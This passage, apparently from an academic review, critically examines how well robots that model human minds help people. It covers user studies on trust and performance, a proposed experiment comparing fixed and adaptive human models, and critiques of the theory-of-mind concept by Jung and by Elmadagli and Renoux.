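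A poor fit doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Ana may have an unknown goal, but she may also be distracted, or the robot may have misjudged how she usually makes coffee. A wrong model can also fit well. When Ana went to the table for the newspaper before making tea, the robot inferred that she wanted her mug and thought it was there. Her walk had a probability of 0.9 under that explanation, so nothing looked unusual until she filled the kettle. The robot therefore has to keep checking its explanation until the episode ends.

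Once the robot detects that its list is incomplete, it can extend its model, as PsychSim and GAP do, which is a change at level (c). If a vision-language model produces the explanation that Ana is using the mug to weigh down the bills, the robot should treat this as one more hypothesis and test it against what she does next. If the explanation is right, she will probably leave the mug where it is until someone closes the window.

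## Do robots that model minds work better with people?

Even if the household robot correctly infers that Ana wants her mug and doesn't know it is in the dishwasher, she may be no better off. If the robot tells her as she is opening the dishwasher, it saves her no time, although she may think the robot is clever. If it tells her sooner but adds a comment about her memory, she finds the mug quickly and likes the robot less.

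Studies of robots that model minds can measure task performance, ratings, or accuracy, which are separate outcomes. Task performance is what the person gets done, and how quickly. Ratings are what people say about the robot, for example that it seems intelligent or trustworthy. Accuracy is how often the robot correctly estimates a person's mental state. Most researchers who have tested such robots with people measured ratings.

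### Explaining a teammate's mistake

In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) built a robot that looks for the reason when a teammate acts unexpectedly. It simulates several versions of the teammate that either hold different beliefs or hold the same beliefs but choose a different action, then picks the version most likely to have acted that way.

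Hiatt and colleagues' robot runs on ACT-R/E, software that simulates human memory and decision-making, including lapses. In one scenario, the robot and a person on patrol have orders to go south next, and then new orders send them west. The person heads south anyway. The robot finds that someone who remembered only the old orders would do this, so it reminds her of the change. Leonardo could not have explained her mistake this way, because it modeled people's memories as being as good as its own.

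Thirty-five people watched videos of the robot with an actor, who did something surprising four times across a patrol and an office scenario. They also saw two comparison robots. One pointed out every difference between what the person did and what it had expected, and the other followed along as though the person were always right. Trafton, in *ACT-R/E*, gives the average ratings, where 7 is best:

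| Robot | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates versions of the person | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Points out every discrepancy | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows the person | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences were significant. The robot that pointed out discrepancies is a useful comparison because it followed a simple, reasonable rule. The rule requires information about what the person should do, but not about why they did something else. This rule alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap in rated intelligence between the worst robot and the best.

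The viewers judged how a robot treated somebody else, and they might feel differently if it corrected them. The study also didn't test whether the robot correctly identifies why people make unscripted mistakes.

### Predicting when someone has forgotten

Trafton also describes a study from the same laboratory that came closer to testing accuracy. In it, a robot predicts whether an interrupted storyteller will remember where to resume. In the robot's model of memory, each part of the story leaves a marker that weakens when the person turns to something else. The storyteller resumes by retrieving the strongest marker, which is usually the latest. If the model can't retrieve any marker, the robot predicts that the person has lost their place.

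The researchers first compared the model with 39 people who memorised a story resembling a soap opera and retold it, half of them with an interruption. The model came within 3% of the number of times people needed help. Another 22 people then told the story to the physical robot. For half of them, the robot repeated the last thing they had said whenever it predicted that they had forgotten, and for the other half it did nothing.

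The robot helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms. The researchers calculated that in the group without help, the model would have identified over 70% of those who needed it, with no false alarms. People who received help rated the robot as more natural and more useful. However, with 11 people per group, these percentages are based on a handful of lapses. A robot that repeated the last sentence after every interruption would also have helped everyone who needed it, and the study did not compare the two.

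The model was fixed, and it carried over to new people. The storytellers in the first study were all women and averaged 20 years old, while half of the people who met the robot were women and their average age was 42. People may forget their place in similar enough ways for one model to serve many of them, but Ana's morning habits are less likely to resemble other people's.

### Telling people what has moved

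*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) combines a Bayesian model of a person's beliefs and desires with a robot that learns to tidy up. The person sees a teddy bear and a ball in a simulated room and tells the robot which to put away first. Fog then hides the room, and the toys swap places. If the person sends the robot to the left for the teddy bear, the robot will find the ball there.

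The robot divides the job into collecting and delivering each toy. During training, it receives a bonus for every step towards the toy the person prefers:

*f* = γ σ(*g*, *s*′) − σ(*g*, *s*), where σ(*g*, *s*) = 1 − *d*(*g*, *s*) / (*w* + *h*)

*g* is the position of the goal, *s* and *s*′ are the robot's positions before and after the step, and *d* is the distance in grid squares. The room is *w* squares wide and *h* squares long, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. In a room of 10 by 10 squares with γ = 1, moving from six squares away to five raises σ from 0.70 to 0.75, so the bonus is 0.05. The robot learns one course of action for people who prefer the ball and one for people who prefer the teddy bear. It then infers the person's beliefs and desires at each moment of the task from these courses of action and what the person could see. Each estimate takes into account what happened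 both before and after that moment.

To test accuracy, Angelopoulos and colleagues worked through two chosen scenarios. In one, the robot reports the swap and the person sends the robot to the other place, so the model infers that the person now knows where the toys are. In the other, the person ignores the report and tells the robot to take the toy in front of it, and the model keeps attributing a false belief until the person can see the wrong toy in the robot's hands. Both results are sensible, but two examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Once only one toy remained, the model could hardly infer which one the person had preferred, because the robot would do the same thing in either case.

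For the user study, 110 people each spent about ten minutes online with one of four versions of the robot:

| What the robot considers | What it does |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Goes where the person said, reports the swap and asks whether to take this toy or go to the other place |
| Beliefs only | Reports the swap and takes the toy |
| Desires only | Goes where the person said and announces that it is picking up the toy they suggested |
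| Neither | Goes to the place the person did not choose and announces that it is picking up the object |

People rated both robots that reported the swap as more transparent than either robot that didn't, meaning that the robots' behaviour was easier to understand and predict, and closer to what people expected. They also thought the robot that considered beliefs and desires understood minds better than the two that ignored beliefs. The ratings of the two robots that reported the swap did not differ significantly on either measure, so the study gives no clear evidence that considering desires as well as beliefs made a difference.

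The two weaker robots were poor comparisons. One said it was taking the toy the person had suggested but took the other toy. The second robot asked for a preference and then did the opposite. A much simpler robot could have reported the swap by comparing the toy it was asked to fetch with the toy it found, without modeling what the person believed. The rating for understanding minds included a question about how much the robot had helped people understand changes in the room. Only two of the robots had mentioned any change, so the answers partly reflected whether people had read the message.

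Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that considering beliefs reduces misunderstandings. They measured whether people felt that the robot had explained the change, but didn't ask them afterwards where the toys were. All four robots put both toys away, so they couldn't differ much in what they achieved.

### Does understanding minds earn trust?

Angelopoulos and colleagues expected people to trust the most transparent robot most. Instead, the only significant difference in trust was between the robot that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither beliefs nor desires (*p* = .014 for trust in its performance and .006 for moral trust). Four robots and two trust scales allow twelve comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that number. Bauer and colleagues cite the study as showing that people find robots that reason about beliefs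 more trustworthy, which is a stronger conclusion than these results support.

Other researchers have studied trust by showing people a robot that understands minds and then testing whether they take its advice. Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021), in *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, recruited 32 students and staff at the University of Manchester and analysed data from 29. Each participant first watched a video of a Pepper robot taking a Sally-Anne test with a cube and two cups. Pepper answered correctly in one version, and in the other it incorrectly pointed to the cup where the cube really was.

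The participants then played a pricing game with Pepper. They chose between two prices for each of 16 household objects, and Pepper disagreed about the same eight objects whatever they chose. People who had seen Pepper pass the test changed their answer 45% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 31% for those who had seen it fail, a difference of about one object in eight.

Mou and colleagues report *p* = .047, but their test statistic gives this value only if they tested for a difference in one direction. The usual two-sided test, which they assumed when choosing the sample size, gives about .09. Detecting an effect of this size reliably with that test would take nearly 80 people.

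The questionnaires were no clearer, and trust ratings were nearly identical in the two groups. The researchers report that people who had seen Pepper pass found it more credible, humanlike and safe. These differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to be significant with 29 people, so the analysis probably treated each person's answers to different questions as if they came from different people. On one of the two likeability scales, people who had seen Pepper fail rated it higher, by a slightly larger margin.

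Pepper didn't use a theory of mind during the game, so the study tests whether a reputation for understanding minds makes a robot more persuasive. It also compares a robot that passed with one that had just made a mistake, and seeing any mistake might make people doubt the robot's prices. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that Martina Ruocco and her co-authors got a similar result with an investment game. On average, people invested more in a robot they had seen do better on the Sally-Anne test, but trust did not differ significantly over the rounds.

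In *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, Rossi, Andriella and colleagues tested the effects of a robot's theory of mind separately from the effects of its mistakes. At a fantasy festival in Barcelona, 123 people played a guessing game with a TIAGo robot and an actor they took for another player. First, the robot guessed when a book was published, after the actor gave it a false hint. The robot either noticed the lie or didn't, and its guess was either right or wrong, which made four groups. Later, the participants guessed a date, and the robot told them they were wrong even when they were right.

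Participants rated the robot about 0.8 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when it recognised the lie, and 1.5 points more reliable when it guessed correctly. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they followed the robot's advice. About three quarters of all participants changed their answer, and Rossi and colleagues report that 30% did so although their first answer had been correct. Many participants also missed the difference the study was about, as only 41% said the robot had recognised the lie and 30% weren't sure.

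Mou and colleagues found a difference in behaviour but not in rated trust, while Rossi and colleagues found a difference in rated reliability but not in behaviour. This may be partly because the Manchester sample was small, and partly because rating a robot's reliability is different from rating one's trust in it. In both studies, following the robot more often was not necessarily good for the participants. Ana, for example, should trust the robot about her mug if it saw where the mug went, and otherwise look for herself.

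*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people's trust in a robot matched what it could do. People worked through an online maze with one of three robot personas: a neutral one, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one that behaved as though it had a theory of mind. People's trust and decisions matched the robot's competence better with the theory-of-mind persona. Because the technical persona also gave explanations, it was a stronger comparison than a silent robot would have been. However, the robot only imitated a theory of mind, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a hidden experimenter produced its behaviour.

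### Did people get more done?

Few of these studies could have found an improvement in performance. Hiatt and colleagues' participants had no task apart from watching. The pricing game gave participants a choice to keep or change, but no score to improve. Trafton reports how well the storytelling robot predicted forgetting and what people thought of it, but not how much sooner they resumed their stories.

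Buehler and colleagues' 2021 study of assistive communication comes closer to an answer. As people made sushi, an assistant told them which ingredient to take when they held a false belief, or suggested the next step. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, those who got this help recovered from gaps in their knowledge much earlier than those who received no information. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot here too, so the result shows that timely information helps, but not that a robot could work out by itself when to give it.

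Ratings also do not always match performance. Callaghan and colleagues' participants taught a learner better when it had a second-order model, but they were no more confident that it was learning, so ratings alone would have missed part of the benefit.

In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022), Maayan Shvo and colleagues studied a robot that reasons about people's beliefs and offers help unasked. According to Bauer and colleagues, people generally found such robots more helpful and socially competent. Bauer's group also cites Filippo Cantucci and Rino Falcone's *Collaborative Autonomy* (2022), on intelligent help, as evidence that people view robots with a theory of mind more favourably, particularly when the help serves the person's own goals. Both findings concern how people saw the robot, and a person may find a robot helpful because it tried to help, even if it saved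 no time.

Bauer and colleagues looked for counts of successful and failed interactions in eight studies, including those by Mou, Shvo, Cantucci, Angelopoulos and their co-authors, and found none. Without such counts, a reader can't tell whether a robot with a high average rating helped nearly everyone a little or helped most people and badly misled a few.

### What was the robot compared with?

| Study | What produced the robot's behaviour | What participants did | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
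|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiatt and colleagues | A model of the person | Watched videos | Pointing out discrepancies; following | Ratings |
| Trafton, storytelling | A model of memory | Told a story to the robot | No help | Accuracy and ratings |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | A simulation with scripted explanations | Gave instructions online | Three robots that ignored beliefs, desires or both | Ratings; accuracy in two examples |
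| Mou and colleagues | A script | Watched a video, then played with the robot | A robot that failed the Sally-Anne test | Following advice; ratings |
| Rossi and colleagues | An experimenter with a script | Played with the robot | A robot that missed a lie | Following advice; ratings |
| Romeo and colleagues | An experimenter | Worked through a maze online | Neutral and technical personas | Decisions and trust |

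In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the robot. This is a good way to test whether a kind of help is worth automating. If people don't benefit when an experimenter picks the right moment to speak, they are unlikely to benefit when a robot has to guess it. But the experimenter supplies the understanding that the robot is supposed to have, so researchers can't tell from a good result how the robot's own errors would affect people.

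The choice of comparison matters just as much. Suppose the robot moves 20 things in a week while Ana is out, and she later looks for five of them. As in the earlier example, a useless search takes her ten seconds and listening to a remark takes two. All these numbers are invented.

| Robot | Remarks | Ana's lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 5 × 10 = 50 s |
| Reports every move when she returns | 20 | 20 × 2 = 40 s |
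| Speaks once she has searched the old place for three seconds | 5 | 5 × (3 + 2) = 25 s |
| Models her beliefs and goals, but misses one search and makes two needless remarks | 6 | 6 × 2 + 10 = 22 s |

The robot with the model saves her 28 seconds compared with silence, but only three compared with the best simple rule. Under that rule, the robot responds when she stands where something used to be, so it needs no record of her beliefs. Comparing the model only with silence would make it seem responsible for a benefit that almost any well-timed remark would bring. Hiatt and colleagues were unusual in including a simple rule that people might want.

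These studies all used short sessions. Mou and colleagues' procedure took about half an hour, while Rossi and colleagues' game and Angelopoulos and colleagues' online session each took about ten minutes. People had little time to tire of a robot's remarks or find out how often it was wrong, and a robot would have had little time to learn about any of them.

### Why the results don't add up

Researchers can usually combine small studies to get a clearer answer than any one gives, but only if the studies manipulate roughly the same thing and measure roughly the same outcome. In studies of human-robot interaction, "a robot with theory of mind" could mean one that simulates a forgetful teammate, one that passed a test in a video, or one whose operator made it notice a lie. Averaging their effects would not show how well any particular ability works.

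In their survey *Robots with Theory of Mind for Humans* (2022), Nikolos Gurney and David Pynadath write that researchers have no agreed account of theory of mind for robots and don't benchmark or validate it consistently. They think this may be holding the field back. In *Theory of Whose Mind?* (2026), Elmadagli and Renoux object that researchers in human-robot interaction treat the concept as an established fact.

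In an earlier survey, Gurney and colleagues suggest that an artificial helper should at least be able to infer beliefs from what it observes, use them to predict behaviour, and handle beliefs about beliefs. Hiatt and colleagues' robot did the first two, while Pepper did none of them during the pricing game because it followed a script. If researchers stated which of these their robot did without an operator, readers could at least see which studies tested the same ability.

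*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) covers 26 theory-of-mind benchmarks, from written stories to changing scenes that combine several kinds of input. Such benchmarks, including those for vision-language models, can make models easier to compare, but high scores, even on many of them, don't show that people interacting with the robot are better off.

Ratings have a further weakness, because people readily interpret robots as if they had minds. Bauer and colleagues discuss a 2020 experiment that replicated five established human tests with three social robots and a human. The tests covered white lies, intentions, facial expressions, tone of voice and false beliefs. People interpreted the robots much as they did the human, as long as the social cues were similar and clear. However, how they interpreted a robot's behaviour was unrelated to whether they said it had a mind.

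These tests measured how people attribute minds to robots, not how robots model people's minds, but they still matter for interpreting the other studies. If a clear gesture or a well-chosen sentence can make people treat a robot as though it had a mind, their impression of how well it understands them is poor evidence of what it has inferred about them. And if what people say about a robot's mind is unrelated to how they interpret the robot, their questionnaire answers may well differ from their behaviour, as happened in Manchester and Barcelona.

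### Comparing fixed and adaptive models

None of these user studies asked whether a robot helps more if it revises its human model. Even Angelopoulos and colleagues, who criticise earlier methods for relying on predefined models of human behaviour, trained their robot before the study and gave everyone the same model. A decisive comparison would need at least four robots with the same body, sensors and phrases:

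1. **A simple rule.** The robot speaks when someone searches a place from which it has moved something.
2. **A fixed model.** The robot keeps its initial assumptions about Ana's habits throughout.
3. **An adaptive model.** The robot starts with the same assumptions and revises them from experience with her.
4. **A borrowed model.** The robot uses assumptions that another robot has learned from somebody else.

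The borrowed model is included as a comparison because a robot may improve just by learning how people in general behave in kitchens. If the borrowed model helps Ana as much as the adaptive model does, the designer could collect better data once and then use the same fixed model for everyone. The results would show that learning about Ana in particular was worthwhile only if the adaptive model helped her more than the borrowed one.

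The robots would have to run without an operator in people's homes for several weeks, so that each could see a habit more than a few times. Partway through, something such as a participant's working hours should change, to show how quickly the adaptive robot recovers after its assumptions become outdated. Each person should have only one robot, since the experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people carry over what they learn about how readily a robot gives way from one robot to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two robots, researchers would need about 64 people per robot, or 256 in all.

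Researchers would have to measure performance, accuracy, and people's ratings of the robot. For performance, they could record how much time people lose in useless searches, how often people undo the robot's work, and how often it interrupts them for no reason. For accuracy, they could ask people, out of the robot's hearing, where they think an object is and what they are about to do, then compare the answers with the robot's estimates. They should ask only occasionally, because the question may itself remind someone that the object has moved. Ratings would show whether people want to keep the robot.

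The researchers should also report results separately for people who fit the initial assumptions and people who don't, because a small average benefit could hide a large one for people with uncommon habits. If Ana behaves just as the designer expected, the robot can't help her much by adapting, and it may do harm if it learns from a few unusual mornings.

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison. Nikolaidis and colleagues came close with a robot that learned how readily each person gave way, but their participants clicked buttons and watched videos, and the robot did not model beliefs. Callaghan and colleagues' learner adjusted to each teacher's biases, but they compared it with learners that had no model of the teacher, not with one whose model stayed fixed. Patel and Chernova's robot adapted over several weeks of household routines, but the people were simulated.

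## Should robots model minds at all?

Some critics reject the idea that a robot should model Ana's mind at all, whether the model is fixed or adaptive. One objection is that people mostly understand one another by interacting, without working out what anyone thinks, and that robots should do the same. Another is that the concept of theory of mind is unsound because psychologists built much of it on a mistaken view of autistic people.

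### Jung's argument

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, makes the first objection. The argument has five steps:

1. Roboticists assume that meaning runs from the inside out. Hidden goals and beliefs cause a person's behaviour and give it its meaning.
2. They assume that understanding a person is a matter of inference, in which an observer works back from the behaviour to the hidden states.
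3. They assume that the behaviour and its surroundings contain all the information needed, so that an observer who takes no part can work out the meaning.
4. Most everyday interaction doesn't fit these assumptions.
5. Robots that rely on them will therefore reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle. They should instead learn policies for entering, sustaining and repairing coordination with people.

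Jung challenges the first assumption by pointing out that the situation often explains behaviour better than an inner state does. Someone who says "thank you" for a kind gesture may or may not feel grateful, but the situation calls for those words. Jung challenges the second by arguing that people usually respond to how the interaction is going, rather than inferring an intention and then responding to it. Their response shows the other person how they have understood the interaction.

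Jung argues against the third that even a wave has only a potential meaning until someone responds. Suppose Ana is on the phone and raises a hand as the robot rolls towards her. She could be greeting it, telling it to stop, or gesturing as she talks. More camera footage may not show which, but the robot can slow down and see what she does next. Jung wants robots to treat each of their own actions as a hypothesis about what is going on, and to try something else if the person's reaction doesn't fit.

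This is good advice, but a designer who believes in hidden intentions can follow it too. If Ana meant "stop" and the robot keeps moving, it has misunderstood her, even if she doesn't correct it. She meant something before the robot responded, and slowing down was a way to find out what she meant.

Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics but argues that it suits only some situations and makes a poor foundation for the rest. How much this matters depends on how common the other situations are, and Jung supports the claim that they are common with examples and other people's theories, not experiments.

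### Where the argument comes from

In *Understanding Others*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher objects that theory-theory and simulation theory both treat people as spectators of one another. In a false-belief task, the child watches Sally and Anne but never interacts with them. Yet even the three-year-olds who give the wrong answer interact with the experimenter and tend to understand what the experimenter wants.

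Gallagher thinks everyday understanding is more like the child's dealings with the experimenter. If someone near a locked door reaches for a set of keys, an observer can tell what they intend from the door, the keys and their posture at least as well as from any guess about their mind. A customer who knows how shops work can recognise the cashier and understand what the cashier is doing. The customer needs to theorise only if the cashier does something strange, such as dancing on the counter. *Social cognition and social robots* (2007) discusses some implications of this interactive view for robots.

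Roboticists can't simply apply Gallagher's account to robots, because it relies partly on what understanding others feels like, and people rarely notice themselves explaining or predicting anyone's behaviour. A robot that sees someone with keys at a door has to compute the person's intention from camera images, whether or not a human observer would experience that step as inference.

Jung's second source is conversation analysis. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) explains that conversation analysts record naturally occurring talk, transcribe it in detail, and try to understand it as the participants do, without starting from a theory. The field grew out of ethnomethodology, the study of the practical methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. *ReStory* (2024) mentions studies in this tradition that examined delivery robots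 on public streets and robotic trash barrels in a New York plaza.

*Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) draws on recordings that include 100 encounters with a Pepper robot in a museum. When an exchange ran into trouble, a bystander would sometimes describe what the robot had just done in a way that let the visitor facing it respond. For instance, if Pepper held out an arm and the visitor stood still, a friend might say that it was offering to shake hands. The movement would then work as a greeting because people treated it as one, regardless of what the software computed.

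The third source is participatory sense-making, a theory Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed in 2007. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) describes it as an account of how people make meaning with others, in which the interaction itself helps create that meaning. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side, although both want to get past. The pattern arises from how their movements depend on each other, not from either person's intention. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot got stuck with its partners in the same way, but the researchers solved the problem by improving its model of the person.

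*Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) is sympathetic to this theory but notes that its concepts have been difficult to model, quantify or implement. Jung suggests optimising robots for responsiveness, for detecting whether someone is reacting to them, and for repair. But a robot rewarded for sustaining an interaction might keep Ana talking when she wants to leave. Jung writes that people keep an interaction going until it makes sense to everyone involved, and whether it makes sense to Ana is a question about her mind.

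### A mistake that hasn't shown yet

Robots can often do well enough by correcting misunderstandings after they appear. In the hypothetical week with 20 moved objects, Ana lost only three seconds more with a robot that waited to speak until she was searching than with one that modelled her mind.

Waiting is a bad policy if the mistake does harm before anyone notices it. Suppose the robot fills the coffee machine with descaling fluid while Ana is out. She comes in, she and the robot say good morning, and nothing seems to need repair until she drinks her coffee. Gallagher's suggestion that people theorise when behaviour is puzzling doesn't help either, because Ana is behaving normally. To warn her in time, the robot has to represent her belief that the tank contains water before anything in the interaction reveals it.

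The robot could warn everyone who enters, but Ana's flatmate Ben helped pour in the fluid and doesn't need a warning. A designer could instead train a policy to warn Ana and not Ben, without programming anything about beliefs. But if the two walk in together and behave alike, the policy can treat them differently only by keeping track of who was there when the robot filled the machine. A robot that does this for every person and object, and uses it to decide what each person needs to hear, is effectively keeping a record of people's beliefs.

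Gallagher's own account may require a robot to keep a record of what each person has seen. He discusses an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in which 15-month-olds seemed surprised when a person's behaviour didn't match what that person had or hadn't seen. Gallagher thinks the infants were interpreting actions in context, so we need not suppose they had ideas about hidden beliefs. But the context includes who saw what, so a robot would need the record under either interpretation.

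### Does the self-driving car avoid inner states?

Jung cites a self-driving car as evidence that a robot can interact well by modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues describe the car in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Cars that only predict other drivers' paths and stay out of the way tend to be defensive and hard to read. This one plans its actions by predicting how the other driver will react to them. Without being hand-programmed to do so, it merges in front of someone to make them slow down, or backs up slightly at a junction so that they go first.

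To predict the reaction, the car treats the driver as someone who maximises a reward. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes this reward as

*R*<sub>H</sub>(*x*, *u*<sub>H</sub>, *u*<sub>R</sub>) = *w* · φ(*x*, *u*<sub>H</sub>, *u*<sub>R</sub>)

Here *x* is the situation on the road, and *u*<sub>H</sub> and *u*<sub>R</sub> are the actions of the human and the robot car. The designers choose the features φ, such as the distance to other cars or to the edge of the road. The weights *w* are how much each feature matters to the driver, and the researchers learn them from people in a driving simulator.

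In an invented example, the robot car edges into Ana's lane. If she keeps her speed, the risk of a collision is 0.3. If she brakes, the risk is 0.05 but she loses a second. Suppose each lost second is worth −1 point to her and a collision is worth −10, which the model multiplies by the risk. Keeping her speed then scores −3 and braking scores −1.5, so the model predicts that she will brake. If a collision is worth only −2 points to her, the scores are −0.6 and −1.1, and the model predicts that she will keep her speed.

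The prediction therefore depends on the driver's reward. Sadigh describes this reward as the driver's preferences, which would count as desires in Bayesian theory of mind. The model does not represent the driver's beliefs, because it treats the driver's knowledge as given and even assumes that the driver knows in advance what the robot car will do. It thus resembles the first, goal-only models of Baker and his colleagues.

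Jung could reply that the reward is only a compact way to predict driving, and that drivers need not have anything like it in their heads. But the same could be said of the desires in any Bayesian model. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the group, is more explicit and describes the driver's actions as observations of hidden parameters, such as driving style or attention.

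The car does support Jung on another point. By probing a driver, it learns something it might never have learned by watching, so its design doesn't assume that passive observation is enough. The car still infers hidden states, though, which shows that participation and inference are compatible.

Leaving out beliefs also has a drawback. In the experiment with attentive and distracted drivers, Sadigh and colleagues modelled a distracted driver as someone who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. But people playing with their phones want to avoid a crash as much as other drivers do, and just haven't noticed the robot car. The driver will carry on under either explanation, but the robot has a reason to sound its horn only if the driver hasn't noticed it.

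Jung also mentions large language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible continuation. They may still represent mental states, since altering the belief-related activity inside such models changes their answers.

### Reasoning about minds when it is needed

A more moderate conclusion is that robots should reason about minds less often. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) recommends this, among other things. It describes four misconceptions among AI researchers, exaggerated for the sake of argument.

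| Misconception | Their objection | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| People have a theory-of-mind module, so AI systems should too | Many parts of the brain contribute, depending on the task | Treat theory of mind as the result of several social skills |
| Every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind | People mostly follow scripts and habits | Use scripts by default and reason about minds when necessary |
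| All theory of mind is the same | It varies with culture, experience and similarity to the other person | Look for common ground, and don't fake human-likeness |
| Current systems already have it | Good test scores may not carry over to real interaction | Test systems in real social settings |

To illustrate the second misconception, they imagine a hot office where a colleague asks you to open the window. You get up automatically, and you wonder why your colleague asked you only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats the decision whether to use theory of mind, and how deeply, as the first step in any task that might require it.

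Some programs do well without modelling what people think. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts a human player's choice about half the time. In a cooperative counting task, partners needed to reason about each other to establish a strategy, but not afterwards, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same.

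Ana's robot could likewise follow a script for most of breakfast. But as the descaling fluid example shows, it has to start tracking who saw what before the script fails. This tracking takes fairly little computation. Working out how a false belief will affect what Ana does takes more, so the robot can do that only for changes that might matter.

The objection to modules is less relevant to engineers. Van der Meulen and colleagues include Scassellati, Görür and Devin among those who gave a robot a central unit for theory of mind, and cite a review of 40 brain studies that found activity in many regions. The review is evidence about people, and a robot doesn't have to be organised like a brain. A separate record of a person's beliefs is also easy to inspect and correct. The objection still matters because a unit built to pass Sally-Anne tasks won't also detect lies or comfort a patient.

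On the fourth misconception, they report that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did much worse when they had to take a character's point of view in a dialogue than when they read the same events as a story. Newer models handle written stories far more reliably. But a model that reads a story is still an observer, so its scores can't be used to answer Jung's question about taking part.

### Did psychologists define the concept through autism?

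Elmadagli and Renoux want researchers in human-robot interaction to abandon theory of mind. Their claim about engineering doesn't necessarily follow from their claim about psychology.

The first part of the psychological claim is that psychologists reasoned in a circle. They described autism as a missing or faulty theory of mind, then used the supposed lack in autistic children as evidence of what other children have. Elmadagli and Renoux cite a review by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, which concluded that the evidence doesn't show that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Many autistic people pass false-belief tasks, which some non-autistic people fail.

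They also consider the false-belief task a poor measure, partly because it relies heavily on complex language. Deaf children whose parents are native signers develop as expected, while those in hearing families without native signers show delays in both language and theory of mind. A child may therefore fail the task because of limited language. When autistic children get better at the task, their parents and teachers don't see a matching improvement in social adjustment. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) complain more broadly that researchers have designed tests to show whether people have theory of mind at all and neglected how well they use it.

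In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, so the difficulty doesn't lie only with the autistic person. He called this the double-empathy problem. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues found that non-autistic people do have difficulty interpreting autistic people's mental states from their behaviour.

These are strong reasons to reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, but weaker reasons to reject the concept itself. Premack and Woodruff introduced the concept in a study of a chimpanzee, and Wimmer and Perner published their false-belief task two years before Baron-Cohen and his colleagues used a version of it with autistic children, so the definition doesn't depend on the supposed deficit. Faults in the task are evidence against the task rather than the concept. Van der Meulen and colleagues,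 who also reject the deficit account, note that many studies link children's scores on standard tests to other steps in their social development. The double-empathy problem also presupposes that people attribute mental states, since misreading a mental state means attributing the wrong one.

The evidence undermines the idea that one standard way of understanding minds works equally well for everyone. People tend to read others more accurately when the others resemble them. The order in which children come to understand minds also varies by culture. In the sequence Wellman and Liu described, children understand that people can believe different things before they understand that people can know different things. Studies in Iran and China found the reverse.

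### Do engineers need the concept?

Elmadagli and Renoux call for abandoning the concept of an artificial theory of mind, but they agree that robots need to handle false beliefs and take people's perspectives to collaborate. They want researchers to study these abilities under their own names and to stop treating an artificial theory of mind as a requirement for social intelligence. They also object to how some researchers have compared robots to autistic people, including one who wrote of "curing robot Autism".

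A designer can accept all of this and keep the robot's software as it is. The record that Ana thinks her mug is on the table is useful if it helps the robot predict where she will look, and this doesn't depend on any theory of child development.

There is still a good case for replacing the name "theory of mind" because it covers so many different abilities. "Tracks what each person knows about where objects are" is longer but much more informative about a particular robot. However, researchers would lose a convenient search term for over two decades of work, and the robot would still make the same assumptions about people.

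### A model built on one population

Elmadagli and Renoux cite evidence that participants in human-robot interaction studies come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the samples also favour able-bodied and neurotypical people. A robot may therefore misjudge people who show attention differently from those studied.

Suppose Ben usually takes in what is happening around him without turning to look. The robot holds up his mug on the way to the dishwasher, as it did with Ana's, and he doesn't glance. With the same human model and even odds to start with, it puts the probability that he is paying attention at 0.11. But that model assumes that attentive people glance with probability 0.9, and Ben does so with a probability of only 0.3. When he is distracted, he glances with probability 0.2, as the model expects. The correct figure is

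0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.47

The robot is confident that he missed the move when it should be unsure. It will keep telling him things he already knows, and may rate him as less attentive than Ana even though he notices just as much.

Training on human judgments can make this worse. If non-autistic observers label videos of autistic people, a robot will learn the observers' misreadings. If the designers then test it against the judgments of similar observers, those misreadings will count as correct answers.

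A second fixed model for autistic people wouldn't solve the problem, because autistic people differ from one another and the robot would have to decide who is autistic, which Ben may not want it to do. The robot could instead learn how often Ben glances at things he has noticed, but it would need other evidence of what he noticed, such as whether he later goes straight to the dishwasher for his mug.

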